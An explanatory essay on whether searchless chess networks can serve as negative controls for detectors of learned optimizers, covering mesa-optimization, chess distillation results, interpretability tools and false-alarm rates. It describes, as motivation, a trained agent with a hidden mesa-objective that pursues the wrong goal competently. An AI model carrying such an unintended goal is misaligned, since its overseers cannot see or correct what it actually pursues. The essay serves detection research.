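# Searchless networks as negative controls for detectors of learned optimizers

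## What is an optimizer detector, and what would a negative control for one be?

An optimizer detector is a method that gives a verdict or a score on whether a system, usually a neural network, contains an optimizer. An optimizer is, roughly, a process that compares options against a goal stored inside the system. Some detectors use only the system's behavior, while others read or alter the numbers inside it. AI safety researchers want such methods because nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs. Training adjusts millions or billions of constants, the network's weights, until the outputs are good, and the result may include a process that pursues a goal.

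A negative control for an optimizer detector is a network known to contain no optimizer, so a sound detector should not find one in it. The best-known candidates are chess networks that choose strong moves without a search program. They qualify only if their internal computation also contains no optimizer.

### One maze, two programs

Suppose a robot has to cross a small maze with five junctions. One program for the robot holds a map. Before the robot sets off, the program traces every route from the entrance, discards those that end at a wall, measures the rest and picks the shortest. Another program holds a table that lists which way to turn at each junction, and it looks up each turn as the robot gets there. If someone filled in the table by running the first program, the robot makes the same turns with either program, and nobody could tell which one it was using by watching it move.

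They behave differently when the maze changes. If someone blocks a corridor and marks the block on the map, the route-tracing program finds a detour, while the table still sends its robot into the new wall.

Psychologists met the same problem in rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews several generations of experiments on two ways of choosing. In model-based control, the animal uses an internal model of its surroundings to build a tree of future states and adds up what each branch is worth. In model-free control, it chooses by stored values learned from past outcomes, which replaces computation with memory. Experimenters usually tell the two apart by devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then offer the lever again without delivering any food. An animal that works out consequences presses less, while one that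 acts from habit keeps pressing. The review also describes a task in whose final phase both kinds of controller would make the same choices for different reasons, as the two robots do before anyone blocks the corridor. Devaluation is in effect a behavioral optimizer detector, and it works only because the experimenter changes the value of the food.

### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents.

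In the maze, the space of options is the set of routes. The objective is a rule that scores every option, for example by the length of the route, and it has to be inside the system and used in the system's own computation. The search is whatever process draws options from the space, scores them and keeps the better ones. The map program has all of these. The table program has none, since it never has more than one route available when it runs, stores no scores and makes no comparisons. Its author did the optimizing beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm; the person who designed it was the optimizer. Their companion post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, adds that a model which learns the correct output for every input separately, as a table does, can never be an optimizer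 in their sense.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly say that two models with identical behavior may carry out radically different computations. The boundaries of the definition are still disputed. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that nearly everyone counts certain hand-written planning algorithms as search, but that people disagree about natural selection and the training of networks.

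Hubinger and colleagues do count training as an optimizer, because the usual procedure, gradient descent, searches through possible settings of the weights for those that give low error. They call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches for high-scoring options, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below". Each optimizer has its own objective. The programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance during training.

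Their example is an agent that earns its reward by reaching doors, in training mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent learned the second objective, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will navigate competently to the wrong things. This failure is worse than ordinary clumsiness because the agent can still plan but pursues the wrong objective. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. More tests in red-door mazes would therefore not show which one the agent learned. A detector that found the search inside the network could give a warning before the blue doors appear.

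### Working things out in advance

Amortization means computing answers during training and storing them in the weights. Filling in a table once and then only reading from it is an extreme case. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes how a model can learn to predict solutions when a system must solve many similar instances of one problem. The model then produces solutions many orders of magnitude faster than a method that solves each instance from scratch.

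Would training favor stored answers or a search that runs at each decision? *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* offers a small model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the options that remain. Let P be the total that training can supply and N the number of situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the optimization that the trained network performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) the share of P that training must spend to build a network able to do so. Each situation then receives

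(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. Take invented numbers: training supplies 10,000 bits, and a network that can do 10 bits of search costs 1,000 of them to build. With 10 situations, stored answers alone give 1,000 bits apiece and the searching network manages 910. With 1,000 situations the figures are 10 and 19. Variety favors search.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* calls this a toy model. For chess, the model's weakest assumption is that no two situations have anything in common. A rule of thumb about forks or exposed kings is useful in a vast number of positions, so the effort of learning it is spread over far more positions than the formula allows. The same post notes that search takes time at every decision, so a limit on running time favors heuristics worked out beforehand over search.

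### How chess programs search, and how a network can copy them

Modern AlphaZero-style chess programs rely mainly on two kinds of network. A policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, and a value network estimates the result of the game from that position. Often one network produces both outputs.

Monte Carlo tree search uses them to choose a move. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of continuations built so far, preferring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have turned out well, or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, gets a value estimate for it, and uses the estimate to update the average at every earlier position on the line. After some hundreds of rounds, it plays the move it visited most. This search is an optimizer under the 2019 definition, with lines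 of play as its options and the estimated result as its objective. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict their surroundings, describes such planning as using computation to deliberate at decision time instead of computing in advance, and says it helps an agent recover from errors in its learned policy.

Distillation moves the results of a search into a network by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower teacher. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero use the results of their tree search to train the network that guides it, which makes the network more likely to propose the same moves without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used an outside teacher, the engine Stockfish, and trained networks to predict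 its evaluations. The student receives positions, moves and scores, but not the tree of variations that produced the scores.

Comparing student and teacher takes a scale of playing strength, and chess uses the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Only differences matter, and only within one pool of opponents: the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues rated almost 600 points higher against humans on the site Lichess than against bots there.

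### Search and look-ahead

Search here means generating several candidate actions or lines, evaluating their consequences and choosing by comparison. Look-ahead means representing a future state or move and using it to choose the current move. Look-ahead is the weaker notion because it requires only a single line, so a system can look ahead without searching.

A puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between look-ahead and search. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. These moves are the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. If a network represents the rook on h4 and prefers the knight move because of it, the network looks ahead. To search, it would also have to follow some other first move to its consequences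 and compare the two. Jenner and colleagues note that they studied look-ahead along one line and did not test whether the network compares several. Evidence of look-ahead alone therefore does not meet the 2019 definition, which requires several options and a score to choose between them.

### Tools for looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. One trip from input to output is called a forward pass. Most internal detectors build on a few ways of reading or changing activations.

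A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network encodes the move it will play two turns later, a researcher collects activations from many positions, labels each with that move, and trains the probe on the pairs. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in AlphaZero, which might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, since the two are correlated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used only to suggest hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm.

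Those other experiments intervene on the model's activations. Ablation overwrites an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and records what breaks. Activation patching is more selective, because it overwrites an activation with the value it took on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, replace one layer's activations with the saved ones, and check how far the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. The sentences are otherwise alike, so components that deal only with grammar don't show up in the result. In chess, the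 pair might be two positions that differ by one piece.

Copying activations from a correct run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. If an output requires two components to both work, restoring only one does nothing, so an experimenter who patches from the correct run one component at a time will miss both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) measures a related limitation in an idealized case, where the measured effect is a cubic polynomial in the activations at several sites with simple linear connections. For two sites, the polynomial has ten terms, and single-site patching cannot detect the three (30%) that mix the sites. For five sites, it cannot detect 40 of the 56 terms, or about 71%. Networks also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work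 in which backup components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, making an important component look minor.

### Positive and negative controls

A laboratory that tests swabs for a virus runs two controls alongside the patients' samples. The usual test copies a stretch of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to give a signal. The positive control is a tube with viral material added on purpose, and the negative control is a tube of plain water. If the positive control gives no signal, the chemicals have failed and the lab can't trust the negative results in that batch. If the water gives a signal, something has contaminated the batch, so a positive result no longer shows that the patient's swab contained the virus.

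For an optimizer detector, a positive control is a network known to contain search, and a negative control is a network known to contain none. A positive control can be built deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers put a tree search into the network's own computation. A false negative is a failure to flag a network that contains an optimizer, which lets through the kind of system the detector was meant to catch. A false positive occurs when the detector flags a network without an optimizer. This may lead a developer to hold back or retrain a harmless model, and researchers may mistake the result for evidence that training produces optimizers.

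False positives do the most harm when optimizers are rare. If a detector fires on 90% of networks that search and 20% of those that don't, then running it on 1,000 networks, 50 of which search, would produce 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Measuring the 20% rate requires negative controls, because positive controls only show how often the detector fires on networks that search.

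Researchers who use probes already run a kind of negative control. Barez and colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the experimenter gives the inputs random labels and trains the same probe again. Any accuracy on the random labels comes from the probe itself, so the relevant measure is selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies. Jenner and colleagues instead trained their probe on a copy of the chess network with random weights. Such controls are necessary because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to an algorithm of the experimenter's choice, a finding by Sutter and colleagues that Barez and colleagues report. These controls guard against finding information where there is none, but not against treating real information about good moves as evidence of search, because a network with random weights does not play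 good moves.

### What "searchless" leaves open

A chess network that plays well without a search program seems to fill that gap, although "searchless" describes only how someone runs the network. Ruoss and colleagues use the word to mean that their engines perform no explicit search at test time. Their main player still compares candidate moves, but only one move deep, and no program explores the positions beyond. It runs every legal move through the network, and a few lines of code outside the network pick the one with the highest predicted value.

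A distilled student may still search internally, because distillation rewards it for matching its teacher's outputs by any means the network can support, including a small search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggested in 2019 that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Jenner and colleagues note that the Leela network they examined resembles that of Ruoss and colleagues in design and strength, and suggest that the Ruoss network may also have learned internal look-ahead or search. A later study, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports evidence that Leela's policy network considers more than one sequence of moves.

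The design of these networks gives reason to doubt that they run a full search. They are transformers, like most language models, and NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and ordinarily cannot run the same layer twice. The network therefore has to learn a step that a search would repeat, such as evaluating a position, separately at each depth where that step is needed. This rules out long serial searches and large enumerations within one forward pass, but the network could still run a short search, or one over something more compact than moves, such as threats. So if a detector fires on a searchless chess network, it may be wrong or it may have found a search, and the lack of an external search program does not settle which.

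## How closely do searchless chess networks match engines that search?

In 2019 there was good reason to doubt that a network could play strong chess without search. According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, heuristics worked out in training suited most machine learning at the time, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. Chess, Go and shogi were the exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the approach "does not scale" in these games, whose variety of positions favors search, and that the best programs therefore used a hand-coded tree search.

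They thought a plain network that could play chess well would plausibly have learned its own tree search, so strong play by a searchless network does not prove them wrong. Either heuristics can produce stronger play than they expected, or the network searches internally. Results from games and puzzles can't establish which is true, but they can show how strong the networks are and how closely their play resembles an engine's.

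### Training a student of Stockfish

The plain network that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind was a deep Q-network, which estimates how good each available action is. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network that learned from an engine's estimates instead of its own games. A revised version of the paper was published as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, with a public dataset called ChessBench.

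"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" drew its data from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023, mostly by people of widely varying skill. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 ran for 50 milliseconds to estimate the result of playing that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values. The labeling would have taken roughly 8,680 days on a single machine.

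Stockfish gives its verdicts in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to winning chances with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns about 75%. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

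The network is a transformer with 16 layers and about 270 million parameters. It takes a position, written as 77 characters, and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each bin. In the preprint, the training loss was the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct bin, so the loss was the same whether the rest of the probability was one bin away or forty.

The published version uses a loss called HL-Gauss, which Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, had tested on the same chess task. It centers a bell curve on the engine's value y and sets the target for each bin to the area of the curve above it:

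p_i = Φ((b_i − y)/σ) − Φ((a_i − y)/σ)

loss = −Σ p_i log P_i

Here a_i and b_i are the edges of bin i, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the width of the curve and P_i is the network's probability for the bin. In the usual setting of Farebrother and colleagues, the curve covers about six bins, so the loss is smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. The change brought the largest chess network almost level with AlphaZero's tree search on puzzles.

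The code that runs the network on every legal move takes each move's value to be the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and plays the move with the highest value:

chosen move = argmax over legal moves a of Σ z_i P(z_i | s, a)

where s is the position and z_i is the value of bin i. In games, the code also adds some randomness to the first five moves, which keeps opponents from repeating a won game, and it has special rules for repeated positions and for positions that are all but won.

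### Student, teacher and AlphaZero

Ruoss and colleagues rate the student at 2299 Elo in a tournament among engines. They rate its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, at 2711, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations of tree search at 2470. By the Elo formula, the student should score about 27% of the points against AlphaZero and under 9% against its teacher.

The puzzle results are much closer. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted one as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of moves. The student solved 95.4%, AlphaZero 95.6% and Stockfish 99.8%. The student and AlphaZero are 20 puzzles apart, too small a difference to show which is better at puzzles. The student still failed far more puzzles than Stockfish, its teacher, at about 460 compared with about 20.

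The teacher was also weaker than Stockfish at its best. Stockfish normally drops poor moves early and spends its time on the promising ones, but Ruoss and colleagues made it spend 50 milliseconds on each move. They also kept its memory of earlier calculations from one candidate move to the next, so it evaluated the first moves slightly less accurately.

In the preprint's tournament, search added about 650 rating points to AlphaZero. Its value network alone, applied to each legal move in turn, rated 1853, while the same program with 400 search simulations rated 2502. The network trained to imitate Stockfish closed most of that gap without search, though it has about ten times as many parameters as AlphaZero's networks.

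### Strong play from a single pass

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger searchless player, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a unit of input and adjusts its attention, the mechanism that passes information between units, to the geometry of the position. The paper's largest chess-playing model, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters. It learned from games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. The policy output learned to reproduce how the search divided its visits among the moves, and the value output learned to predict the result of the game.

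Monroe and colleagues tested two ways of choosing moves with it. Leela-CF-policy runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. Leela-CF-value evaluates the position after every legal move, as the value-based players above do.

| Player | How it chooses | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero | tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
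| Leela-CF-value | one pass per legal move | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% |
| Leela-CF-policy | one pass | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% |
| Student of Stockfish | one pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |

The Leela-CF ratings come from a separate tournament. Monroe and colleagues put them on the same scale by fixing the student of Stockfish at 2299, so the near tie between Leela-CF-value and AlphaZero with search is inferred from a chain of comparisons, not a direct match. They also reran the student on the same 10,000 puzzles and got 94.2%, so differences of about a percentage point between papers mean little.

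Leela-CF-policy is rated 75 points higher than the network distilled from Stockfish, even though it does about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic per move. It needs only one pass per move, and each pass takes less arithmetic. Architecture accounts for much of its strength. A convolutional network of almost the same size from the Leela project was rated 2096 when it played from a single pass.

Search still helps a network this strong. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in the full Leela engine with Leela-CF, the engine gained over 100 points. Versions of Leela that combined Chessformer networks with search won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

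### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Leela-CF-policy beats the student of Stockfish in games but solves slightly fewer puzzles. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) studied this kind of divergence in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, using the released Leela network corresponding to Leela-CF. They argue that imitating search prepares a network poorly for playing without it. The number of visits a search gives a move is only a rough guide to how good the move is for a player who cannot search afterwards. The training games also come from a player that searches, so they lead to different positions from those the network reaches without search.

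Their remedy was to let the network play itself, with no tree search in training or in play, and adjust it for about 2,000 steps. If a move led to a better position than the network had estimated beforehand, training made the move more likely. On its own this caused a collapse, with one opening line receiving 99.9% of the probability. They therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered plausible:

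penalty = β Σ π_base(a) log(π_base(a) / π(a))

Here π_base and π are the original and adjusted probabilities of move a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum grows quickly if π falls toward zero on a move that the original network favored.

The gains were small. On a new set of 100,000 puzzles, the original network solved 93.85% and the version with the best rating solved 94.72%. That version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that it was the best of many configurations, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain.

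A comparison model used the same network and the same number of training steps, but trained only on puzzle solutions, with every test puzzle removed. It solved 96.80% of the 100,000 test puzzles and 68% of the hardest ones, compared with 60% of the hardest for the original network. But its rating was 258 points lower, and in games against the original it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Another version, trained with a strong reward for spreading probability over many moves, still solved 83.1% of the 10,000 older puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

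Miłosz and colleagues attribute the puzzle-trained network's collapse to the positions it learned from. Every puzzle contains a winning idea, but most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles gets little practice in quiet play. The result weakens any claim that a network matches a planner if the claim is based on similar puzzle scores. The Stockfish-trained network and AlphaZero differ by only a fifth of a point on puzzles but by 171 points in rating.

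### How much of the strength belongs to the network?

Most of the players in the table are a network plus some code. A critic would most obviously object to the loop that generates every legal move, scores each one and picks the best. Under the 2019 definition, this arguably makes the whole player a very shallow optimizer, even if the network inside it is not.

Ruoss and colleagues reply by distinguishing their main player from a variant that predicts the value of positions instead of moves. The variant's code has to construct each next position before scoring it, so they concede that this may count as a one-step search and do not call the variant searchless. The main player scores moves directly in the current position and never constructs a later one. This answers a complaint about looking ahead, but the main player still compares options by score. The network scores one candidate move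 per pass and the surrounding loop compares the scores, so it matters whether a detector is testing the network alone or the network together with the loop.

The loop also applies some of the rules of chess. The training data contained no illegal moves, so the network's scores for illegal moves are arbitrary. When Ruoss and colleagues let the network choose among all 1,968 encoded moves, its top choice was legal in 0.5% of test positions.

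A policy network avoids both problems. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to predict Stockfish's best move directly, and it almost always chose a legal move. Among small models trained on equal amounts of data, however, it rated about 250 points below the player that scores moves. They suspected that the labels caused the gap, since a best-move label contains no information about the alternatives, and expected that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would largely close it. Leela-CF fits that explanation, because its policy output learned from a full distribution of visits and trails the value version of the same network by only 92 points. Leaving aside grandmasters and labels, Leela-CF-policy is therefore the better answer to the objection about the loop, since its strength comes from one pass through the network and the remaining code only rules out illegal moves and takes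 the maximum.

Even that last step can change the rating, so a rating describes a network together with its rule for choosing moves. Miłosz and colleagues had the original network sample moves from its own probabilities, then repeated the test with the probabilities sharpened in clear positions. The sharpening alone raised its rating by 361 points.

The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations gets more problematic help, because Stockfish itself sometimes chooses the move. Ruoss and colleagues put every forced mate into the top bin, whether it takes three moves or thirty, so several moves in a winning position may look equally good. Since the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can keep switching between winning plans until it blunders or draws. To work around this, when the network rates its top five moves all above 99%, the code checks with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agrees,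 plays Stockfish's choice among the five.

A search program does run in those positions. This fallback can win only games that the network has already brought close to a win, so it doesn't explain the strength of the opening and middlegame. But it does convert advantages into points, and ratings are calculated from points. Anyone using this player as a negative control also has to remove the fallback first, because the control is supposed to contain no search.

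A smaller patch deals with repetition. The game is drawn if a position occurs three times, but the student's input contains only the current position, so the code sets the value of any move that would cause a third repetition to 50%. Leela-CF's input includes the previous seven positions and repetition markers.

### Had the student seen the answers?

Ruoss and colleagues report that 14.7% of ordinary test positions and 1.33% of puzzle positions were also in the training data. The overlapping ordinary positions were mostly from the opening.

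The overlap hardly affects the puzzle result. Even if the network had memorized the solutions to all 133 overlapping puzzles, it would still have solved about 95.3% of the rest. The overlap also gave it little practice in popular openings, because Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions and training passed through the data fewer than three times. The training set also holds about 57 labels for every parameter in the network, so the network has little room to store a literal table of answers.

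These counts only cover identical positions. Two positions that differ by an irrelevant pawn count as different, even though the network could treat them alike. Amortization would look like this if the stored answers generalize. Low overlap is therefore good evidence against rote memory, but it doesn't show that the network works out each position afresh.

### Rating pools and the word "grandmaster"

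On Lichess, the network trained to imitate Stockfish earned a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people and 2299 in 228 games that were nearly all against bots. Its tournament rating is also 2299 because Ruoss and colleagues used the rating against bots to set the tournament scale.

They suggest three reasons for the gap, two of which concern the measurement. People tend to resign lost positions, while many bots play on and give the network time to lose its advantage. People on Lichess also rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have diverged. The third reason is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which engines punish. Masters who reviewed its games found that most losses to bots came from a single blunder, such as a bishop capture that lost a piece to a simple pawn move. They described its style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that were difficult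 for people to handle but that an engine could refute.

For a comparison with planners, the lower number is the relevant one. It comes from games against engines, and most strong engines search.

Ruoss and colleagues called the play "grandmaster-level" in the preprint's title but dropped the phrase from the published one. They based it on the network's rating against people and acknowledge that they did not test the network under official tournament conditions. Miłosz and colleagues speak of master strength instead. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, which give each player hours. The only other record they know of is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Their caution seems right, although it has little effect on the comparison with engines.

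Ratings among networks can also mislead because, as Miłosz and colleagues note, players in a closed pool may share blind spots that none of them exploits. Their fine-tuned networks all descend from one original, so shared blind spots could plausibly explain gains of ten or twenty points. They are less likely to explain the much larger gaps between the student and the engines that search.

### Equal scores, equal moves, equal values

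A searchless network could match a planner by getting equally good results, by choosing the same moves, or by assigning the same values to moves and positions. If players pick the moves they value most, each of these criteria is stricter than the one before. Players with identical values will choose identical moves, apart from ties, and players who choose identical moves will get identical results. The reverse does not hold. For example, two people with the same rating may play entirely different openings.

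Equal results are the easiest kind of match to get, because any planner can serve as the comparison. For example, one could cut AlphaZero's simulations until its rating fell to about 2299. In this sense searchless networks already match planners. The student of Stockfish matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles, and Leela-CF-value appears to match it in rating. Neither has reached Stockfish, even when Stockfish has only 50 milliseconds per move.

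For equal moves, the preprint reports how often the student's first choice is also its teacher's.

| Student's size | Same first choice as Stockfish | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 0.269 |
| 136 million | 68.5% | 0.295 |
| 270 million | 69.4% | 0.300 |

A player that agrees with Stockfish on 69.4% of moves would choose a different move about 12 times in 40. The 69.4% is slightly inflated because some test positions also appeared in the training data. If the network agreed with Stockfish on all of those, its agreement on the rest would be about 64%.

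Many of these departures are harmless, since a position often has several good moves. Monroe and colleagues note that perfect agreement is impossible in their own tests because Leela's search is partly random and several moves may be equally good. Counting only first choices also hides near misses. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the positions where the original Leela network failed a puzzle, it had ranked the right move second. Their self-play training recovered many of the missed moves, but none that the network had ranked sixth or lower.

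At 50 milliseconds per move, some of Stockfish's labels must be wrong, and no network can predict random errors. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on labels from longer searches and tested each against labels made with the same time limit. Agreement was 62.2% at 50 milliseconds and 63.0% at half a second. If label errors were the main cause of the disagreement, searching ten times as long should have raised agreement by more. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the networks' own limits, at least at this size.

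The last column of the table concerns the order of all the legal moves. Kendall's τ takes every pair of moves and checks whether student and teacher put them in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no relation. At 0.300, the network and the engine put about 65% of pairs of moves in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This is low for a network that plays so well, perhaps partly because most legal moves are bad and the order of two losing moves has no effect on play.

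For the same reason, τ only indirectly tests whether two players assign equal values. They could agree on every value to within a point and still order nearly equal moves differently. Some disagreements are larger. In one game that the masters examined, the student favored a rook capture and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. The masters agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the student's estimate also favored White. The bins also limit agreement, because a network that learns the same label for every forced mate cannot recover how far away the mate is.

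Ruoss and colleagues take their scaling experiments to suggest that a large enough network with enough data would close the gap to Stockfish, though they do not claim to have shown this. In the table, doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters raised move agreement by less than one point, which gives some reason to doubt that scaling would close the gap for moves in particular.

The networks match some planners in results, but they do not match their teacher, Stockfish, in moves, and the evidence suggests that they do not match it in values either. This limits how useful the student and Stockfish are as a test pair. They choose different moves in about three positions out of ten, and the student blunders more, so a detector could tell them apart by counting blunders, without measuring anything about search.

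## Why must a detector be tested on networks that behave like planners but do not search?

Counting blunders would distinguish Stockfish from its student network without detecting search. A detector that reads a network's activations could also respond to some property other than search, and this would be harder to notice because the detector's score does not show which property produced it.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 strong game-playing networks with a built-in tree search, and 100 networks of the same design with random weights. They train a classifier on the networks' activations, and it separates the two groups perfectly. The classifier may have learned to recognize search, but one that responded only to skill would have scored just as well, because only the networks in the first group play well and carry information about good moves.

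Search and competence are confounded in the sample. They occur together, so the classifier's success cannot show which of them it responds to. Size and training data can also be confounded with search, because the planners may be larger than the other networks or may have learned from stronger games. A comparison network rules out competence, size or training data as the explanation only if it matches the planner in that respect.

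| Comparison network | What it shares with the planner | What differs besides search |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | design, size | training, skill, all knowledge of the game |
| Trained on shuffled labels | design, size, training inputs | skill in new positions |
| Trained on another task | design, size, successful training | training data, skill at this game |
| Weaker player of the same game | design, size, perhaps training data | skill |
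| Matched non-searcher | all of the above, including skill | ideally nothing |

Competence is the most important confound in practice because developers would run a detector on capable networks rather than untrained ones. Many capable networks behave as if they planned, so any false alarms would come from those that do not search.

### What a positive result is worth

The earlier example of rare optimizers is one case of a general formula. If a share p of networks search, and a detector fires on a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then the probability that a positive result is correct is

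p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Consider a hypothetical case in which 10% of capable networks search and the detector catches 95% of them. Among 1,000 networks, it flags 95 of the 100 that search. If it also flags 5% of the other 900, it raises 45 false alarms, and a positive result is correct 95 times in 140, or about 68% of the time. If it flags 60% of them, it raises 540 false alarms, and a positive result is correct 95 times in 635, or about 15% of the time. The developer learns almost nothing from a positive result in that case, because 10% of the networks search to begin with.

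The same detector could have a false-positive rate of 5% on random networks and 60% on competent networks that do not search. A researcher who measured only the first rate would put 68% confidence in alarms that deserve 15%, and further tests on random networks would not reveal the mistake. With these numbers, most alarms are false once the false-positive rate exceeds about 10.6%.

One control network is not enough to measure the false-positive rate f. If a detector raises no alarm on n independent controls, the highest f compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% for one control and about 14% for 20, and it takes 59 controls to get below 5%. The controls also have to resemble the networks on which developers will use the detector, so 59 copies of one chess model trained from different random starting points would not be enough. An alarm on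 a single control is more informative than no alarm, because it would happen only one time in 20 if f were 5%.

### Block's conversation machine

The argument so far assumes that a network could behave like a planner without searching. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block gave the best-known argument that the same behavior can come from different processes. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

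Block's counterexample is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only a finite number of strings of sentences fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers lists all those in which at least one party's contributions make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

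Block calls the device a string-searching machine, but it only looks for a match and never scores one reply against another, so it does not search in the sense used here. It is a much larger version of the table that steers a robot through a maze.

Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio. The radio gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears each question, whereas the machine's programmers never hear the questions it answers. In a related example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Like the radio, Jones passes on replies from people who are responding at the time. A distilled chess network is closer to the machine, because its teacher finished its work before the game began. The network distilled from Stockfish is a mixed case, because its code still consults Stockfish in positions that are nearly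 won.

Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because the view he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is. The objection that it could not be built rests on the number of strings involved. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

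That answer is enough for Block's purpose, but a detector has to work on networks that exist, and none of them can hold such a table. If every network of practical size had to search to behave like a planner, behavior alone would be enough to detect search. Block discusses a similar argument, in which a critic redefines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the resources required. Block points out that this condition already concerns the internal process. Likewise, inferring a network's mechanism from its small size requires evidence about what small mechanisms can do without searching.

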